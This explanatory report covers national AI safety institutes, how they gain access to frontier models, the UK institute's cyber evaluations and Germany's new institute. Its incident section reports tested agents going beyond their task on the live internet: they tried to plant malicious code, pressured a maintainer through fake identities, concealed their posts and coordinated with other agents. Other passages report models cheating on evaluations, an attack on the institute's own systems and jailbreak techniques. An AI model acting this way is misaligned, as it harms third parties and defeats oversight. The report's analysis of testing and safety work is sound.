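# Government Access to Frontier AI Models: National Safety Institutes and the Dispute over a US Veto

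## What does a government ask for when it seeks early access to an AI model?

When a government seeks early access to an AI model, it asks the developer to let officials examine the model before its public release. The motive is usually security. A new model might help someone break into computer networks or plan a biological attack, and a government wants to know this in time to act. A few companies, most of them American, build these models, so officials in Berlin, London or Tokyo who want early access must ask a foreign company to let them examine its most valuable product.

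The models at issue are *frontier models*. The usual definition comes from the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), a set of voluntary pledges that sixteen AI companies made in May 2024. It covers highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Nine of the sixteen companies were based in the United States, and none in Germany or Britain. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition that includes anything no more than a year behind the state of the art. Governments mostly want to see the newest models, so the companies' stricter definition fits the dispute better.

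The term *home government* also comes from the pledges. It means the government of the country where a company has its headquarters, regardless of where else it has offices. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has staff in London, but its home government is the US government.

Governments usually ask for access through an *AI safety institute*, a government organisation that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Some, including Britain's, now have "security" in their names instead of "safety". *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists such bodies in ten countries and the European Union. Few of them regulate anything. Wählisch notes that Britain's institute can find a dangerous capability but cannot necessarily make the company strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. The institute Germany approved in June 2026 will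 likewise have a "purely non-regulatory mandate", according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026).

### From the public interface to the weights

"Access" can mean anything from a login to a copy of the model. With the most limited access, a tester sends the model questions through the same interface as a paying customer and reads the answers. This shows how the finished product behaves with all its protections on, and whether a *jailbreak* (a prompt that tricks the model into ignoring its rules) gets past them. It adds little to the risk the developer already takes with every customer.

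When a model refuses a request, such as explaining how to attack a power station, the tester cannot tell whether it is able to comply. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that limits on the number of queries may stop testers from running enough trials for a statistically sound result. They worry most about false negatives, where testing misses a dangerous capability.

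Testers ask for a version with reduced safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and run separate filters, called classifiers, on its inputs and outputs. A "helpful-only" version lacks the refusal training, and the developer can also switch off the classifiers. Testing the model without these protections shows roughly how much help it could give someone who had defeated them.

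*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave American and British government testers versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. The testers built attacks against the less protected versions, then refined them against the more protected ones. A false note claiming that a human had already reviewed the material could get past an early classifier entirely. Another attack led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because fixing that one vulnerability would have left similar ones open. Anthropic chose what to include in this account, but it had little reason to invent flaws in its own safeguards.

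Sharing a helpful-only model sharply raises the risk to the developer. The model will assist with a cyberattack if asked, so a dishonest tester or a leaked password could lead to real damage. Honest testers can also cause accidents. Wählisch recounts that in July 2026, an AI agent under test at Britain's institute tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

Testers may also ask to see the model's reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. The full text can help a tester tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is deliberately underperforming, and it sometimes reveals dangerous reasoning that the final answer leaves out. But it may not record everything the model computes, so a chain of thought with no signs of trouble is only moderate reassurance.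 Developers worry that a competitor with enough of these transcripts could train its own model on them.

The terms for levels of access are not settled. Charnock and colleagues count both helpful-only versions of a model and access to its chain of thought as "black-box" access, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Brundage and colleagues classify chain-of-thought access as "gray-box", which gives a partial view of the model's internals. A government that uses one of these labels in an agreement would do well to list what it expects to receive.

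A government may also ask for internal documents, which concern the company as much as the model. These can cover the training data, the developer's own test results, the design of the safeguards and known weaknesses. Anthropic says it gave government testers its safeguard designs, detailed content rules and live classifier scores, and that this let them aim at likely weak points "rather than searching blindly". Developers can also disclose very little. OpenAI once gave METR, an independent evaluation group, only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The assurance had some value, but METR could not check it.

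A leaked safeguard design would help attackers get around the safeguards, and a description of training methods would be very useful to a rival. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work with several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They suggest borrowing remedies from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, supervised reading rooms and accounts that expire on a set date.

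The deepest access is to the *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a full copy can run the model without the developer. Several kinds of access fall between the interface and the weights. A tester might see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, retrain the model on new data to bring out hidden abilities, or inspect its internal activity as it runs. These methods can uncover dangerous behaviour that questioning alone misses, but they also reveal more about the model. A skilled analyst may be able to work out details of its size and architecture from the word probabilities alone, and fuller access could in some cases allow someone to reconstruct part of the weights.

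Testers can inspect a model deeply without receiving a copy of it. They can use a special connection while the model stays on the developer's servers, or they can visit the company's premises. This matters politically because "full access" sounds like a demand for the model's weights, though it often need not be one.

Governments sometimes host models themselves. OpenAI agreed to place one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory (OpenAI, *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*). By August 2025, Venado was running the models on a classified network, according to the US nuclear security agency (NNSA, 2025). But the host was the developer's home government, and it wanted the models for research, not to test them.

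### Before release and after it

An institute may also test a model that is already on the market. When the US institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, it secured access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to NIST, its parent agency. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* explains that a review after release can still uncover problems, but earlier testing gives the developer a chance to change the safeguards before launch.

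Early testing has weaknesses. The developer may keep changing the model after the institute tests it, so the public may get a slightly different version. Testers may also have too little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. They write that testers given three weeks or less can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, warns that many pre-release tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and a score on one of these is weak evidence of what a model adds to a real operation. Early access is still useful, but these weaknesses are reasons to test models both before and after release.

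The meaning of "release" has also become unclear. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Selected companies can therefore be using a model before a foreign government has access to it. "Pre-release" here means before general availability.

### Testing a model and putting it to work

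A government may want *testing access* to a model, to evaluate it and learn about its dangers. It may also want *use access*, to do its own work with the model.

The original Claude Mythos shows why the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic unveiled it in April 2026 as a model that finds security flaws in software, and shared it through a programme called Project Glasswing. The Decoder reported that the members were twelve American technology companies and forty other organisations that Anthropic did not name. Claudia Plattner, president of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), said in *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026) that her staff had learned something about how Mythos works from talking to its developers but had not yet been able to test it.

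An agency in the BSI's position has reason to want both kinds of access. With testing access, a small team could assess the threat in a few weeks by measuring how well Mythos breaks into systems and how well its safeguards hold, preferably using a version with those safeguards reduced. With use access, the agency could use the model to find and repair flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids before an attacker finds them. That takes months or years, and many more people. The benefits can be large. US authorities say that Mythos found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours, according to Euronews' *Anthropic-KI knackt geheime US-Systeme binnen Stunden* (2026).

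Objections to testing are mostly that testers learn how the safeguards work and that an unwelcome finding may delay a launch or embarrass the company. Objections to use are about the power a model gives its users. A flaw found so that someone can repair it can also be used to break in, and a foreign state might keep the discovery for its own spies. Each additional user also increases the risk of theft or misuse. Testing carries some of these risks too, since testers may handle an unprotected version, but there are far fewer testers and they have the model for a limited time. A developer or a home government could therefore reasonably allow testing and refuse use.

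In practice, access to test a model and access to use it can overlap. In June 2026 Anthropic was preparing to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Glasswing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) describes the programme as a way for key organisations to "test Mythos capabilities". But heise online's *Securing Software* reported that when Anthropic opened the programme to organisations in more than 15 countries, the stated purpose was to search for vulnerabilities in important software. An agency that joins learns a good deal about the model by working with it, but joining does not give it the helpful-only version or the internal test results that an evaluator would ask for.

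### What states promised at Bletchley and Seoul

Governments took up the idea of testing these models at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, when leaders of ten countries, including Germany and the United States, met with the EU and the main AI companies. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed that models should be tested both before and after deployment. They also recognised a growing role for governments in making sure that outside evaluators examine the models "developed within their countries". Under the same statement, governments remain responsible for protecting their citizens when a model is deployed in their country, wherever it came from. The participants did not settle what should happen if those two principles conflict. Britain launched its institute, the first of its kind, at the same meeting.

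The same ten countries and the EU went slightly further in Seoul in May 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders "support" one another's efforts to create or expand safety institutes. In the annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they "commend" that work and announce an ambition to link the institutes in an international network. Pralle and colleagues treat Germany's new institute as fulfilling this commitment. The leaders committed to building and connecting institutes, but nobody promised the institutes a model to test. The annex mentions sharing information about models only "as appropriate", and it describes the institutes' work as covering "commercially and publicly available AI systems", which excludes unreleased ones.

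The companies' own pledges from the same summit show more about how they ranked governments. The companies said that in assessing risks they would consider results from independent evaluators, "their home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate". A foreign institute could qualify as an independent evaluator or through the home government's approval. The pledges gave it no standing merely because people in its country would use the model.

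### Two consents

A foreign institute therefore needs the developer's consent, and it may also need the consent of the developer's home government. It needs the developer's consent because national institutes generally have no legal power to demand a model, although the EU's AI Office, which is a regulator, does. The US institute, now called CAISI, also depends on voluntary agreements. It has them with five American developers, some of which supply versions with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. But CAISI doesn't need a foreign government's approval to test an American model.

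For governments outside the United States, the developer's agreement may not be enough. In June 2026, the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States. The restriction was temporary and applied to access in general, not specifically to safety testing. But the staff of a British or German institute are foreign nationals, and a contract with Anthropic would not have exempted them.

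## How does Britain test models before release, and what has it found?

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models before release. It has no statutory power to demand a model, and Wählisch points out that its access depends on companies choosing to cooperate. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gives it the job of informing policy and supplying "technical tools for governance and regulation" rather than acting as a regulator.

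UK AISI had begun testing models before deployment by February 2024, three months after its launch at Bletchley Park. Its index of its own work lists the arrangements that followed. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, and late that year their institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. By September 2025 UK AISI was describing its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft to test dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Some of the cooperation also covers the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI systems, and in July 2026 UK AISI published early lessons from attacking them.

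UK AISI can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In July 2026 it reported that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). By May 2024 its technical team had more than 30 researchers, and that month AISI announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it tests. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in the two years to the end of 2025. Its Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, had £27 million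 from AISI and its partners by February 2026.

UK AISI runs the tests in its own research environment, on virtual machines (simulated computers) that keep the model away from the institute's other systems. The isolation is imperfect. In an April 2026 experiment, the institute put an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw inside such a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

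### One evaluation from start to finish

In its first year, the AI Security Institute concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best then available. Claude Mythos Preview, the original Mythos model, announced by Anthropic on 7 April 2026, was an obvious candidate. The institute had early access to it, according to *That Mythos moment* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and could compare it with earlier systems because it had been running cyber tests since 2023.

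For a cyber test, the institute normally switched off the developer's cyber classifiers, which it can do as a trusted partner. It then ran the model as an *agent*, a system that issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, often over hundreds of steps.

The AI Security Institute first tested Mythos Preview on *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the agent must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The challenges range from beginner to expert level. The institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert tasks. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

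A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill at a time, but a real intrusion requires many in sequence, so UK AISI also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an agent has to take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial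 systems.

Testers have to check how a model got its score before they can trust the result. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations by looking for ways around the task they were supposed to solve. The institute searches transcripts for cheating with an automated monitor, which is checked against examples that people have identified by hand. It warns that the monitor may miss some cases, so the counts are minimums.

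The published result came from a simulated network that nobody was defending, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real one. The testers had also given it initial access to the network. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", but could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. But the result may also understate the model's ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit. An attacker who paid for more computing time could probably get further.

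### How quickly the tests became too easy

Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to solve one of UK AISI's ranges from end to end. In May 2026 the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which outperformed GPT-5.5. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be partly luck. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before.

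UK AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, as The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It was unclear at the time whether their results were the start of a new trend or a one-off jump.

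The next big result came in December, after UK AISI had spent the intervening months building harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The two successful models found ways in that the builders had not knowingly left, whereas on a range with a planted weakness, a model only has to find what the testers have hidden.

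GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 cautions that the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company's network. The NCSC nevertheless responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

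Besides testing for hacking, UK AISI studies chemical and biological risks and whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In November 2025 it published alignment tests of three Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5.

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute used results from pre-deployment tests to examine how well AI systems can be monitored. Developers often rely on monitors, which are frequently AI models themselves, to read an agent's actions and reasoning and stop it before it causes harm. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and the accompanying technical report found that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. For instance, models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors have less to read. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence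 & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the changes came faster than they had expected. Findings like this depend on comparing many models from several companies over time, which no single developer is well placed to do.

### The July 2026 incident

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took actions against real people and organisations on the live internet while nobody was watching them closely enough. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the fullest account.

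To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, the testers ran seven models through the two ranges in a total of 122 runs. The developers' cyber classifiers were off, and agents had open internet access so that they could download the tools they needed. In ten runs an agent went beyond the task, and the investigators counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

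In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also tried to get real people, or their AI coding tools, to run files it sent them. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

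The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Its security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when an alert flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. By then the behaviour had lasted up to three days.

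The actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about a fifth. That fraction is not a reliable measure of how often the model misbehaves, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and agents in later runs built on what earlier ones had left. UK AISI also says it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

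The institute accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going outside its limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. The activity was caught by general network security monitoring, which was not designed to follow an evaluation as it ran. These mistakes don't fully explain the agents' behavior, since in some runs an agent acted the same way even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

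UK AISI had already seen similar behaviour from a model given an impossible task and an open internet connection. On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, it published its study of cheating, which included a cyber test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model had written and run code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which also set off a security alert. The institute now says that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

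UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised that, before resuming them, it would tighten control over internet access, add live monitoring of evaluations, and redesign the tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its limits. By 1 October it had made these changes with help from the NCSC and was able to restart most of its testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It also said it planned to have METR review the incident.

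The episode led UK AISI to simulate the same kind of attack. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The incident gives developers reasons both for and against handing over an unprotected model. UK AISI found the problem itself and published it in detail, but it also let a partner's most dangerous model operate on the internet without adequate monitoring.

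### What early testing has changed

In the best-documented repair, which Anthropic described in 2025, the company restructured its safeguards because of an attack devised by government testers. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says, in general terms, that developers regularly use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards.

UK AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a way of bypassing a model's safeguards that works across many kinds of request. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025. It is hard to know how much the institute contributed to this increase, because developers have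 their own reasons to improve their safeguards and employ their own testers. Every system that UK AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way. In February 2026, the institute also published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours of human effort a jailbreak takes may become a less useful measure.

Evidence that early testing changes releases themselves is much weaker. There seems to be no public example of a developer postponing or cancelling a launch because of what UK AISI found. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview early, and Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, but nothing published shows that the British results influenced that decision. Anthropic included the restriction in its announcement on 7 April and had its own evidence of what the model could do.

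UK AISI could have obtained many of its results just as well after release. Testers need a model without its classifiers to measure what it can do on a cyber range, and the developer can supply that version at any time. The institute published the Zero Energy results after GPT-6.2 Astra was publicly available, which did not make them less informative. A two-week delay would also make little difference to estimates of how fast cyber skills are growing, because those skills double every few months.

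Safeguards are different because customers can start looking for ways round them as soon as a model launches. If testers find one two weeks later, the developer can still repair a filter on its own servers, but every customer has already had two weeks to find it. Testing before release avoids that exposure. The benefit could be small for a minor flaw and very large for one that helps someone make a weapon.

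Early results also give defenders more time, although the release date is not always the most important deadline. If open-weight models do trail the frontier by four to seven months, testing a closed model at launch gives a country several months' notice of what anyone will be able to download and run without safeguards. Testing a few weeks before launch lengthens that notice only slightly. The case for insisting on pre-release access is therefore strongest for testing safeguards, and for models that would be dangerous in the first days of public use.

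Some of UK AISI's influence is on its own government, where early access to models matters less. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement on AI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported his remarks alongside the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". The institute bases that view on years of testing many models, before and after release.

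### What the institute cannot do

If UK AISI finds a serious danger, it can tell the developer, warn ministers and publish, but it cannot force a repair, a delay or another test. Wählisch also sees a problem in its dependence on the companies, because an institute that criticises a developer too forcefully may lose access to that developer's next model. It is hard to know whether this has ever led UK AISI to soften a report, since the evidence would be material it chose not to publish. The incident report suggests at least that it will name a partner's model when the findings are embarrassing, though it had to admit its own mistakes there too.

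A developer can mention in its report on a new model that a government institute tested it, but Wählisch notes that the company need not disclose what the testers found, how it responded, or whether they thought the response was good enough. A reader who learns only that UK AISI tested a model cannot tell whether the testers found no problems or found flaws that the developer never fixed. The institute could reduce this problem by publishing a short summary for every model it tests, but it would need to withhold some details for security reasons, and a developer that disliked the practice could stop cooperating.

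Companies can withhold a model from testing. In September 2026, when the White House asked developers to hold new models back from British testers, Anthropic declined to submit one for the second time in a month, as Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

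## What is Germany building, and what access can it get?

Germany is building an institute on the British model, more than two and a half years after Britain launched its own. The German institute, DE-AISI, formally opened in Berlin on 31 August 2026 and uses expertise from two existing federal agencies. As of early December 2026, it has no public agreement with any developer, and there is no public record of DE-AISI or any other German authority testing a frontier model before release.

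### The debate over Mythos and the banks

The idea of a German institute predates Claude Mythos. Germany backed the creation of such institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and Pralle and colleagues note that a group of researchers proposed a design for a German one in October 2025. Wählisch writes that the idea gained wider attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's financial system.

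That debate began within days of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Reuters' *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026) reported on 16 April that cybersecurity experts thought banks were especially exposed because of their old computer systems. By then the German Banking Association was consulting its members' cyber experts, the finance ministry and other authorities.

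Officials at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, soon called for wider access. Its president, Joachim Nagel, told a conference in Rome on 21 April that "all relevant institutions should have access to such technology to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Eight days later the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, said European banks needed Mythos to protect themselves against attacks by this new kind of model. Only some American banks had it at the time, according to Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026).

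Theurer was asking for use access, so that banks could defend their own systems. The government would not have learned from this what the next model could do or how well its safeguards worked. Germans were relying on Britain for that knowledge. In a letter of 7 May calling for action on cybersecurity, *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), an AI industry association cited UK AISI's finding that Mythos could carry out a many-step attack on a company network without human help.

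Germany's National Security Council approved the institute on 8 June. The council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, includes cabinet ministers and the security agencies. Until then the BSI, the federal cybersecurity agency, had been responsible for this work, according to Express' *Merz will KI kontrollieren*. The next day the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the institute should bring together world-leading experts, advise the government and quickly test new models such as Mythos, dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* reported.

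In early August, before the institute officially existed, a spokesperson for the digital ministry reportedly confirmed that a small "nucleus" was already operating and that the government would add to it step by step. The formal announcement followed on 31 August, and dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) noted that there was no photo call or ceremony.

### A virtual institute inside two agencies

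The government describes the first version of DE-AISI as "virtual". It is not yet a separate legal entity, and it draws on staff and expertise from two existing agencies. The BSI covers security, chiefly what models can do in cyberattacks. The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, or BNetzA), best known for regulating telecoms and energy networks, covers safety more broadly. According to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), the two agencies together study leading models, focusing on cyber risks and, increasingly, on the risk of people losing control of powerful systems.

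This division of labour could be awkward. The agent that tried to plant malicious code during UK AISI's tests in July was carrying out a cyberattack and had also escaped its operators' control. A German team investigating a similar case would need both agencies from the start. The digital and interior ministries set up the institute jointly. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, had argued for the digital ministry to host it and for one ministry to have a clear lead, so that the institute could make decisions quickly.

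DE-AISI has no regulatory mandate. The government wants it to test, research and advise, and the BSI has said that the institute will not enforce rules or police the market. Both agencies behind it do enforce rules, however. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) said on 29 July that it will coordinate German enforcement of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and supervise kinds of product that had no regulator before. The BSI has enforcement powers in information security.

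The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, also wants more regulation. In October she criticised AI companies for a lax attitude to cybersecurity, called their voluntary commitments inadequate and demanded technical rules specifying who owns an AI system, what its task is and what it may do, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor*. Her position doesn't change the institute's mandate, but a company that sends DE-AISI a confidential model will know that one of the institute's parent agencies is calling for new rules on companies like it.

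The government has not publicly settled what happens when the institute finds something dangerous. If its testers discover that a new model can take over a typical hospital network, they can tell ministers but cannot order a repair. Wählisch asks which authority could demand one, when the BSI, the network agency or the EU AI Office would have to be involved, and when the public should be told. He warns that without a formal process for acting on findings, Germany could produce impressive research that changes nothing. That process would sometimes require giving a regulator confidential information about one company's model, and developers may be unwilling to share a model on those terms.

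He also wants the institute to learn from the accident in Britain by tightly controlling outside connections, monitoring tests as they run, setting firm limits on the agents' behaviour and having someone independent review any serious accident. These precautions matter for access as well as safety, because a developer has little reason to trust a new laboratory with an unprotected model if the laboratory can't contain it.

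### How much should the institute cover?

The institute's scope has already grown. The National Security Council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, but the nucleus then took on safety as well, and the August announcement promised a second phase with more topics and capacity. The government also wants the institute to assess AI's opportunities as well as its risks, and to pass security findings to businesses and civil society. According to Pralle and colleagues, the announcement does not fully specify the limits of the longer-term mandate.

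In its position paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), the association Bitkom proposes a German institute that would only research frontier models and report on them to the government. It would study four dangers: offensive cyber skills, help with building weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and mass manipulation. Bitkom would keep it out of labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics, because other bodies already deal with them, and would leave data centres and industrial competitiveness to other parts of government. Bitkom argues that a narrow mission would help the institute resist political pressure and protect its technical reputation.

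Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want a broader institute. Wählisch reports that they want it to study how AI affects people at work, in hospitals and in their dealings with the police and other public services, as well as privacy, ethics and human oversight. Three DFKI researchers, Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski, developed a detailed concept with colleagues from Oxford, Freiburg and CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre. In CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, Baum warns against simply building another centre and adding to fragmentation. He describes the institute as an umbrella organisation that would connect frontier companies, German industry, researchers, standards bodies and agencies such as the BSI.

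The choice affects how much the institute depends on American companies. To study the dangers on Bitkom's list properly, testers need the newest models with reduced safeguards, which only the developers can supply. But much of what the DFKI researchers want to examine is already in use in Germany. An institute could study how a hospital uses a diagnostic system, or how an employer uses software to sort job applications, without seeing any model before release. A broad institute would still have plenty of work if developers refused access, but it would have fewer people for each task.

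A small institute probably does better to start with a few subjects and do them well, which favours Bitkom's plan for the first phase. But Bitkom is not neutral. It represents more than 2,300 companies, including nearly all the big global technology firms, and many of them would rather deal with a research partner than a regulator. The DFKI researchers also have a fair point, since most people in Germany will encounter AI at work or in a public office long before anyone uses an AI-built weapon against them.

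Pralle and colleagues point out that developers deciding whether to share an unreleased model need to know if the institute will remain a scientific partner or later move into areas close to regulation. If a government promises a broader second phase without saying what it will include, developers have a reason to wait.

Pralle and colleagues would also have the institute test models outside the AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which covers roughly the most powerful ones. They give the example of genome language models, which learn from DNA sequences and might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. A specialised model like this could be a serious threat without being good at anything else. But they caution that if "frontier" includes too much, the institute could lose its focus.

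### Money, pay and legal form

The German government does not appear to have published a budget for its institute. Bitkom wants it to match Britain's, which has £66 million a year, employs over 250 people and pays more than the rest of the British civil service. Bitkom proposes at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that, released in stages and only as the institute hires top people. Another German proposal is for €60 million a year.

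Pay may be a bigger obstacle than the total budget. Pralle and colleagues cite a report by the payroll company Rise in which pay for AI safety and alignment specialists rose by 45 per cent after 2023. One company's figures are only a rough guide to the market, but Germany is competing with some of the richest employers in the world. A German rule, the *Besserstellungsverbot*, also stops bodies funded by the federal government from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees.

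Pralle and colleagues suggest getting round this by setting up the institute as a *GmbH*, a limited liability company, wholly owned by the government. Bitkom also supports this. SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk innovation, is already a state-owned GmbH with its own law. That law lets SPRIND pay above the normal limit on its own authority when it has compelling reasons. It also lets the agency carry 30 per cent of its annual federal money into later years, so it can change plans without waiting for the next budget. For an institute whose priorities may shift within weeks, this flexibility could be almost as useful as the freedom to pay more.

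SPRIND has both freedoms because parliament wrote them into a statute, and founding a company would not by itself secure either. Bitkom therefore proposes a quick cabinet decision to create the company, followed by a law that would exempt it from the pay rule and eventually make access to classified information possible. Without the law, the company would still struggle to hire.

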